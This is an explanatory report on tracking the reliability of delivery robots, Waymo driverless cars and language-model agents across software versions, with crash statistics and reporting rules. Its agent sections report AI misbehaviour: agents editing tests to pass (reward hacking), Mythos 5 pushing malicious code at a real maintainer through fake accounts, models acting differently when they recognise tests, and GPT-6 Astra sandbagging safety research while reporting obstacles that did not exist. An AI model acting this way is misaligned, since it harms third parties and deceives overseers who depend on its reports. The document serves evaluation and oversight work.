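3. Install the new version on a small, randomly chosen part of the fleet.
4. Compare it with the old version, which continues to run on the same streets on the same days.
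5. Extend the release in steps or roll it back, and keep the withdrawn version's hours and failures in the log.

Suppose the delivery robot's maker has 100 robots, each driving ten hours a day, and the old version hits fixed objects 6 times per 1,000 hours. The maker installs an update on ten robots for ten days, which gives 1,000 hours, and plans to roll back if there is an eleventh collision. If the update has changed nothing, the chance of a needless rollback is 4%. The chance of a rollback is 65% if the update has doubled the collision rate and 97% if it has tripled it. Engineers can check the total number of collisions every hour without causing more false alarms, because the total can only go up.

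A fixed trigger fails when conditions change. If it snows throughout the trial and every robot's collision rate doubles, a harmless update has a 65% chance of triggering a rollback. The 90 robots still running the old version would have about 108 collisions instead of their usual 54, so the engineers could infer that the snow was to blame. The maker should therefore base the trigger on a comparison between the two groups. The ten robots that receive the update should also be chosen at random, because robots from the quietest streets would make any update look safer than it is.

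Collisions with people need a stricter rule. One injury is weak statistical evidence that the update is worse, but the maker loses little by pausing the release to investigate. The maker also has to make sure it can roll back the update, because the old version may not work with new maps or sensors. Rolling back also restores every fault that the update repaired. For systems that learn in use, Tate and colleagues suggest resetting them to the state in which they entered service.

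The limited release mostly catches common faults. A new fault that causes one collision in 20,000 hours has only a 5% chance of appearing during the limited release, but it would cause a collision about every 20 days in the full fleet.

### How field data differ from test data

Somebody is usually watching during a test, but a robot on the street may scrape a parked car at night and log only a slight bump. Engineers can estimate how many collisions they miss by comparing their log with an independent source. Suppose the log holds 40 collisions from one month and residents report 20, of which 10 are also in the log. The log therefore contains half of the collisions that residents reported. If it contains half of all collisions, there were about 80, although the two lists together contain only 50. The true total is probably higher, because quiet collisions tend to be missing from both lists.

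The required crash data rarely include failures without a collision, such as when a car blocks an ambulance but hits nothing. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) describes this gap among others. In July 2026, NHTSA raised concerns with developers about cars that impede emergency crews, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

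Fleets also grow, which raises the number of failures even when each car improves. Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared California incidents with mileage from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly count rose very slightly, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. At that pace, the rate would fall by about 1.1 over four years, compared with an average of 1.67, but the data varied so much that neither trend was statistically significant.

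As the fleet changes, operators add cities, hours and types of road, so the newest miles are often unlike those that justified the first licence. Removing the safety driver also changes the record, because disengagements disappear from the log and mistakes that a driver would have corrected can become crashes. Remote staff can guide a car that requests help, but they usually cannot brake in time to prevent a crash.

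### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest public record of driverless cars in service. It takes its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts them whoever was at fault. For comparison, Waymo uses police-reported crashes in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Its results to June 2026, after 271.3 million miles, are as follows:

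| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Chance alone does not explain gaps this large. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's injury rate, calculated with the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses, is 0.58 to 0.78. The estimate for serious crashes is less certain because there were only about three, but its interval still corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. The choice of benchmark matters more for injuries. Waymo assumes that police never learn of 32% of human injury crashes, and without that adjustment the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

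The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, checked the comparison by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 federal reports to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve the automation. From the remaining descriptions, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%).

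In San Francisco, Waymo's study uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the dense streets where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark and 76% fewer than Teoh and colleagues' benchmark. For crashes of all severities, the San Francisco reduction was only 35%, though Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may partly explain the smaller reduction.

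Waymo's advantage in injuries is partly due to empty cars. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the car was occupied. The airbag figures are a useful check because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

Critics also object to using the average human driver as a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes many old cars mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, done in collaboration with Waymo, which found that its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That answers much of the objection about old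 cars, but the comparison group still includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept the average driver as a baseline but deny that beating it makes a fleet "safe".

Nobody can run the same check on most other operators because, as Jang notes, crash-rate studies can cover only companies that publish their mileage.

### Is Waymo's crash rate falling?

A low average rate does not show that reliability is improving. Waymo pools all its software releases in these figures because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. If a release had doubled the injury rate for the latest 10 million miles, less than three weeks of driving at the 2026 pace, the published average would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.70.

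Subtracting Waymo's figures to December 2025 from its June 2026 figures leaves the newest six months, which allows a rough comparison. The table covers the four cities that appear in both releases, with crash counts calculated from the published rates and mileages.

| | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes | 122 | 54 |
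| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Reduction against the benchmark | 82% | 82% |

The injury rate fell by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 40% fall to a 13% rise. But the human benchmark fell by almost as much. Since Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, the cars probably spent more of 2026 on streets where people crash less. The biggest change was in San Francisco, where the benchmark for the new miles works out at about 5.3, down from 7.5. A change in Waymo's method between the two releases could have had a similar effect. In either case, these data do not show that the driving itself improved.

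Serious crashes are even less informative. The published figures imply three up to December 2025 and none since. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be about a one in five chance of no serious crashes over the new miles. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report, so the latest figure may still rise.

The yearly rates in Teoh and colleagues' study were 3.05 crashes per million miles in 2021, none in 2022, 1.75 in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024. The 2021 figure is based on a single crash. The rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, but the 95% interval ranges from a 62% fall to a 19% rise. Waymo's cars have kept a large advantage over human drivers while their mileage grew enormously. That is good evidence of safety, which an operator could reasonably care about more than reliability growth, but it does not justify a forecast that the next version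 will be safer.

### School buses in Austin

Crash rates also may not reveal that a system keeps breaking a requirement. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. During the 2025–26 school year, cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo's cars repeatedly failing to stop.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district to reassure it about software updates. The district replied that it had documented 19 violations, five of them after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025).

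Waymo had identified a fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined. On 1 December another Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025).

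On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The district's count was 20 the next day, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The count had reached 23 by 23 January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation (Education Week, 2026).

The district counted 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and four in the next two months, which included the winter holidays. The update may well have helped. Waymo's Austin fleet drove about as far in the first half of 2026 as in all its previous history, so its cars were probably meeting more buses by then. But the district knew only the number of violations. To calculate a failure rate, or to check the claim about human drivers, it would also have needed the number of stopped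 buses that Waymo's cars met, which Waymo could supply from its own logs.

One of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes the 12 January incident. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

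A log that recorded only "passed a stopped bus" would not distinguish this event from the earlier software fault. Fixing this problem requires different measurements, such as how often cars query assistants about buses and how often the assistants answer wrongly. It also requires deciding whether a car should ever accept "no" when its cameras show flashing red lights. The requirement applies to the whole operation, including the staff who advise the car.

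A staged licence would have set the response in advance. If the update had changed nothing, violations would have continued at about 1.5 per school week, and two school weeks without one would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. The authority could have restricted driving during bus hours until Waymo showed two school weeks without a violation. Because the restriction would also have kept the cars away from buses, Waymo would have had to collect that evidence with safety drivers on board or on a closed course with real buses.

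### What operators have to report

In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes but not mileage. A crash can be reportable if the automation was active in the 30 seconds before it and, for example, someone died, someone was taken to hospital, or a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. The school-bus violations would not have been reportable without a crash.

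The order originally required companies to report any crash with physical contact that might have caused damage, but since 16 June 2025 minor crashes have been reportable only if the property damage meets a threshold. A chart of all reported crashes could therefore show an improvement that month even if every car drove as before. Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments remained reportable, so their counts are safer to compare across the change. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to mark the best report for each crash, stop companies from redacting whole descriptions, and require mileage by month, place and type of operation.

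The order's future has also been uncertain. It was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to make it permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. In a May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, NHTSA asked for three more years of reporting with modifications. In June it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The US regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, still includes a planned rule on assessing automated driving, with metrics for tracking safety outcomes.

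Since 2014, California has required companies testing autonomous cars to report every crash that causes injury or even slight damage. The state also collects the mileage and disengagement reports that researchers have used to test growth models. Now that the federal reporting threshold has risen, a fleet's state and federal crash totals for the same month can differ even when both are correct.

Under the United Nations rules, authorities approve vehicles before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in use, correct the gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. Because that authority grants approval, it can link field evidence directly to permission to operate, a link that a crash database alone does not provide.

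Military guidance comes closest to staged licensing. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends testing after acceptance, monitoring during operation, and certifying a system for particular tasks. The department's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) calls for organisations to share and reuse test results as software arrives in small increments. Both documents are guidance, so a programme that wants task-based certificates to lapse after a major update must write that condition into its own plans and contracts.

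## Growth records for language-model agents

Almost any release of a software agent built on a language model could be a major update. The model chooses each step, such as searching the web, running a command or sending a message, and surrounding code called a scaffold carries it out. A developer that installs a new model therefore replaces everything that makes decisions, whereas the delivery robot's maker can retrain the vision model and keep the planner, the emergency brake and the map.

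An agent's work can also change faster than a robot's. A shop's agent may answer questions in spring and issue refunds by autumn, so its earlier log may not cover refunds. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

Agents are easier to track in one respect, because their transcripts record every action and often the model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found unauthorised actions in a July 2026 test and then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Testers can also run an old model and its successor on the same tasks on the same day, if the developer keeps the old one available.

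### Measuring more than average success

Suppose the shop's agent handles 80% of refund requests correctly. It may fail every request that involves a voucher and get the rest right, or it may fail one request in five at random. If only voucher requests fail, the shop can send those to a person, but if the failures are random, a person has to check every request.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They run each task several times, find the share *p* of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always fails on voucher tasks and always succeeds on the others scores 1, while one that succeeds on every task 80% of the time scores 0.36.

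The Princeton team applied twelve measures, including outcome consistency, to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

| Dimension | What the testers did | Trend across releases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Outcomes still vary, with little improvement |
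| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but sensitivity to wording varies widely |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was | Stated confidence matches success rates better, but on GAIA it separates successes from failures no better than before |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | Far fewer violations in recent models |

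An overall score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose only slightly over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the average because averaging would hide rare, severe violations.

The study uses "reliability" in an unusual sense, since its measures are meant to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. The newer models completed more tasks, which is reliability growth in the engineering sense. A flat overall score means users still cannot tell which tasks an agent will fail, or whether it will succeed at the same task tomorrow. The score should eventually improve if success rates keep rising, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task must score 0.96 for outcome consistency. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so the plateau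 may not have lasted.

Running each task only five times also distorts the score. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance produces some lopsided results. This also shrinks every difference between two models by a fifth, which makes small gains harder to see but cannot make a large gain look like a flat trend.

Inconsistency affects regression tests too. If a new model fails an old task 20% of the time, a single rerun will miss the problem four times out of five. Testers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

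More runs of the same tasks cannot make up for having few tasks. Suppose an agent completes all 130 runs of the τ-bench tasks, five for each of 26 tasks, without breaking a rule. If the runs are independent, the upper bound on the violation rate is 2.3% with 95% classical confidence. If all five runs of a task always turn out alike, the bound is 11%, because the test contains only 26 independent observations.

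The oracle that judges whether an agent succeeded can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks after other researchers found errors in them, such as incorrect answer keys. The agents' measured accuracy then rose and their confidence looked better calibrated, although the agents had not changed.

### How often agents cheat

An agent told to make a program pass its tests may edit the tests instead. Developers call this reward hacking, and they can count it as a failure because the agent did not do the task as intended. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and reports how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

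Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even the lowest rate may matter in use. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have many opportunities a day to cheat. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 50 opportunities a day has a one in three chance of cheating at least once. The average may also hide failures that are concentrated in a few scenarios. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average of 0.8%, but a customer whose work resembles that one scenario faces a rate of 20%.

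The tracker compares different models in one season, so its results cannot show whether any developer's models are improving. OpenAI's model had a low cheating rate, for example, but the results don't show how often its previous model cheated. A growth record requires testing successive versions of one product on the same scenarios, with the same tools and instructions.

Sorting one company's models by date is not enough to track reliability growth either. Gray Swan lists Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, dated 12 November, at 18.6% and Gemini 4 Neon, dated 18 November, at 8.0%. These are probably two products from the same family rather than a model and its repaired version, so the 57% drop probably doesn't represent six days of improvement.

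Changing the test suite can have as large an effect. Claude Opus 5.5 has an 11% chance of cheating on CheatBench, a similar test run by the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. A developer that used CheatBench for one release and Gray Swan's scenarios for the next could report a fall from 11% to 4.1% even if the model had not changed. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, also told IT Brew that telling an agent to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating, so a log should treat a new instruction as a new version.

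All these figures depend on how much cheating testers detect. In a separate study of cheating, UK AISI used a language model to search transcripts and treated the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST describes its own counts as what its current review tool detects, not as absolute claims about a model. Asking agents whether they cheated can't replace detection, because models in the AISI study admitted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, according to National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They "Cheat"*.

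### When the agent recognises the test

UK AISI's July 2026 incident began with a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had a simulated company network to work on and open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

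The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are counts rather than failure rates, and the actions are far from independent because most came from a single agent.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let models continue from the edited summary in a simulation, and separately asked the models about the situation.

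With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. An assessor who judged the model by its answers would have recorded an improvement, though its actions had not changed. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Newer Claude models did much better, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replay from one point in the transcript, in which Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of runs and three other models attacked in 0% to 13%.

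But the newer models wrote more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected a test generally did not attack, and think this suspicion may explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or test recognition explains the newer models' behaviour.

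The attack rate alone cannot settle this. In an invented example, testers run an old and a new model 100 times each, and both models attack in 10% of the runs where they recognise the test and 40% of the runs where they do not.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it recognised the test | 10, with 1 attack | 80, with 8 attacks |
| Runs in which it did not | 90, with 36 attacks | 20, with 8 attacks |
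| Overall attack rate | 37% | 16% |

The overall attack rate falls by 57%, but the new model is just as likely as the old one to attack when it does not suspect a test. If it rarely suspects a test in real use, customers will see almost no improvement.

Comparing only runs in which the model does not recognise the test gives the right answer here but is unreliable in practice. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The tests it fails to recognise may be the simplest ones, which offer less incentive to attack. Few such runs may remain, and even 20 runs with no attacks would be consistent with an attack rate of up to 14%. The comparison might also hide a real improvement, because a model trained to check whether its targets are real will probably also detect more fake ones.

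Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. They have a strong reason, since Mythos 5 repeatedly described real people as simulated and attacked them. But discarding only the good runs from recognised tests would distort the trend. In the example, it would leave 37 attacks in 91 runs for the old model and 16 in 28 for the new one, an apparent rise from 41% to 57%. A record should show all the runs, both those in which the model recognised the test and those in which it did not.

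A model may also be left out of the record because it recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions. If later models recognise tests even more often, the record will have gaps for the newest versions, where assessors most need data.

### What monitoring in use can add

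More realistic tests would help. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts, but it admits that its methods for measuring whether models recognise tests are imperfect and that models may recognise them more often than researchers believe. OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and it monitors models during internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

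Monitoring real work gives developers a second trend to compare with test results. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of test runs and 4% of similar real tasks. If its successor cheats in 0.5% of test runs but still in 4% of real tasks, cheating has fallen only in the tests. Military equipment shows a similar gap between development and operational tests, but with language models the gap may widen as stronger models recognise more tests.

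Real use also exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of one such failure, which its researchers noticed when they gave GPT-6 Astra safety research. The model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In a follow-up test on matched coding tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was framed as safety research and 16% when framed as capabilities work. OpenAI had not seen this in GPT-5.6 Sol, so a perfect record for the older model would not have predicted it. The company has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

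OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the problem. METR, which evaluates AI models, is more optimistic about monitoring in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. None of the agents in its collection effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But the collection includes only incidents that somebody discovered, and evidence in a log helps only if the monitor interprets it correctly. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

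Developers therefore need to check a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers examine 3,000 and find no violations, they can claim with 95% classical confidence that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged sessions contain a violation they would recognise. In a service with a million sessions a day, nearly a thousand sessions could still contain missed violations each day. A sample of this size can be used to check a trend in common cheating, but it cannot rule out a rare attack on a stranger.

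### What carries over to a new model

The old model's failure rate is a poor guide to the new model's, even with conservative Bayesian methods for comparing versions, because an assessor must justify the belief that the new model is no worse. Evidence about the developer's repair process can support that belief. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Such an investigation can show whether the developer finds the causes of failures or only suppresses the symptoms.

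The most useful evidence is whether a repaired failure stays repaired in the next model, both on long tasks and in direct questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have generalised less well to difficult, long tasks. At three new models a year, building a long enough record of such repairs would take six years, because 95% confidence requires 18 clean updates in a row.

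Unchanged safeguards carry over better to a new model if they do not depend on the model's cooperation. An agent on a computer with no network connection cannot send malicious code to a stranger, whichever model it uses, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may work well on one model and badly on the next. The record also has to count attempts to get past a safeguard. The Hacker News reports that no agent escaped AISI's sandbox, an isolated test environment, but also that none tried, so those runs do not show how well the sandbox would resist a stronger model. Even a well-tested safeguard needs new tests when a model is better at finding ways around it. A staged release limits the damage if those tests miss something.

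Almost all of the measurement suite can carry over, and it makes the other evidence comparable. The developer should keep the suite's items out of training, preserve the scaffold and instructions, and rerun old models whenever it corrects a task or changes the detector. It should also add harder scenarios before cheating becomes too rare to measure. If the old model cheats in 0.8% of runs, showing that a new model cheats half as often would take about 6,100 independent runs of each model.

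## Reviewing a growth record and deciding what further test is needed

Someone outside the development team eventually has to judge the growth record, whether it tracks an agent or a robot. Suppose a town requires the delivery robot to average at least 150 hours between collisions with fixed objects. The maker freezes a version and submits the 1,000-hour log, which contains ten collisions. The power-law curve fitted to that log gives a current mean of 179 hours between collisions. The town's reviewer must decide how much to trust that figure and how many more hours the frozen version has to drive.

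### Six questions, in order

| Question | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim is the maker making, for which version and conditions? | The claim covers "the robot" and names no version, streets or season | Ask for one sentence with a number, a version and an operational profile |
| Does the log hold all the exposure? | Driving hours disagree with battery or delivery records, or version numbers skip | Compare the log with a source the engineers do not control |
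| Did any definition change? | The failure rate drops just as a new scoring rule starts | Rescore the old runs under the new rule |
| Did past forecasts hold? | Nobody wrote forecasts down beforehand, or most were too optimistic | Set the curve aside and use the latest version's own data |
| What changed last? | A retrained model or new sensor arrived after most of the logged hours | Run regression tests, then a test long enough to stand alone |
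| Who collected the data? | One team wrote the software, scored the failures and chose what to submit | Have an outsider rescore a sample of the raw data |

The order saves work, because a reviewer who doesn't know which version the claim covers cannot judge what changed last.

Part of the first question is who needs convincing. Tate points out that vendors, buyers, regulators and the public need different arguments. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 MAX, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers but was irrelevant to regulators. The town's requirement covers only fixed objects, so injuries to people need a separate claim with its own evidence.

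Nuclear regulators put the burden of showing that an operating history is complete on whoever wants credit for it. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a common position of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, requires evidence that the data collection missed no safety-significant fault. It also notes that plants have traditionally recorded operating experience only when something went wrong, so their records leave out the uneventful hours.

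A record with no failures needs the same scrutiny. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing a company's claim that its power reactor software had run for four or five decades without a failure. A reviewer would need to know which versions ran, how often they had to act, and whether anybody would have noticed a failure.

The robot's estimate is very sensitive to missing events. Adding one unlogged collision at 900 hours would lower it from 179 hours to 149, just below the requirement. Deleting the last real collision, at 950 hours, would raise it to 221. Deleting the first, at 10 hours, would lower it to 164, because the curve would then show less improvement. A maker who counts events strictly for old versions and leniently for new ones therefore raises the estimate in both ways. Rescoring early and late events blind,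 as in the check for drifting reviewers, would reveal the difference.

### Pressure on the numbers

Once a permit depends on a trend, the manufacturer has reason to improve that trend by any means available. Zhao and colleagues' warning about disengagement rates applies to any tracked figure.

Engineers can tune a system to whatever the tests measure. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Tuning can also happen without deceit. If a robot's log counts trees and lamp posts but not parked scooters, its engineers will naturally spend their time on trees and lamp posts.

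A maker can also lower a failure rate without repairing anything by avoiding hard conditions. Keeping the robots in after dark reduces their collision rate, just as moving the truck to highways reduced its pooled violation rate. The reviewer should compare rates under the same conditions and count refused orders as failures of the delivery requirement.

Reports can also understate how serious a failure was. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and in November 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the company had admitted submitting a false report and would pay $500,000. A count of crashes would still have been correct, since Cruise had reported the crash, but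 the report omitted the behavior that most needed repair.

Selective publication is harder to detect because each published record may be accurate. A robot that was not improving would produce a Laplace result this good about 4% of the time. If a maker runs 20 programmes on robots that are not improving, the chance that at least one looks this good is 56%. The remedy is to register every programme and version before its first run, so that the reviewer can ask what happened to any that were not published.

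To guard against tuning, the reviewer holds out a few requirements or streets that the engineers never see. If collisions with the listed objects fall from 10 to 4 per 1,000 hours while collisions with held-out objects stay at 5, the engineers have probably improved the robot's handling of the listed objects more than its general ability to avoid obstacles. Once the engineers know the held-out results, they can tune to those requirements too, so the reviewer has to keep replacing them.

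A sealed recorder with its own bump sensor and clock would give the town an independent record of operating hours and impacts that the maker cannot edit. It would miss light brushes against hedges, but the reviewer could use it to check whether the maker's log omits any hard impacts.

### What standards accept as operating history

Standards bodies have long had to decide how much credit past use deserves. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2016) sets conditions for calling existing software "proven in use" under IEC 61508. NEN (2018), the Dutch edition of EN 50129, covers electronic systems for railway signalling. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) compares its rules on service history with those of other industries.

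| Standard | What must stay unchanged | How similar the use must be | How much history |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, software | The software element and its hardware | Same inputs, sequences and timing, at the same relative frequency | No fixed number of hours; only the two lower of four safety levels qualify |
| EN 50129, 2018 edition | The specification; the equipment itself "essentially unchanged" | At least 10 systems in different applications | At least 100,000 operating hours and one year |
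| DO-178C | Nothing absolutely, but the applicant must control and analyse every change | A relevant environment, with extra verification where it differs | An amount agreed with the certification authority |

The robot's speed limiter might meet the IEC conditions because it compares one number with another, but its vision model could not, since the same combination of camera images hardly ever recurs. IEC warns that analogue inputs can make the demonstration difficult. Omron, a maker of industrial controls, adds that a proven-in-use claim cannot replace the standard's requirements for hardware architecture or for how a system behaves when it detects a fault. *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), guidance from the 61508 Association, says the end user must ensure that the safety system complies.

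The railway standard EN 50129 treats field experience as optional support, because even a long record may not show enough reliability. A record of 100,000 hours without a hazardous failure shows, at 95% classical confidence, a mean of at least 33,000 hours between such failures, but even the lowest safety level in IEC 61508 requires 100,000. Under EN 50129, operating hours count only for functions that the system used. A self-test routine that looks for broken hardware has not been tested if the hardware never broke down, and neither has an emergency brake that was never needed. For existing equipment, the standard requires a plan for handling product changes and suggests disabling automatic software updates. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) is the British version of a new edition that superseded the 2018 text in May 2026. Slovakia will not withdraw the older edition until 31 May 2029, according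 to ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026).

DO-178C's conditions for using service history come closest to a review of a growth record. Applicants must define what counts as an error, state any rules for excluding data, show that the error history is complete, and explain any rising trend in problem reports. They must also specify in advance which problems would invalidate the history. These conditions are hard to meet. When Mutuel and colleagues turned them into decision diagrams, most paths ended with the applicant discarding the service history.

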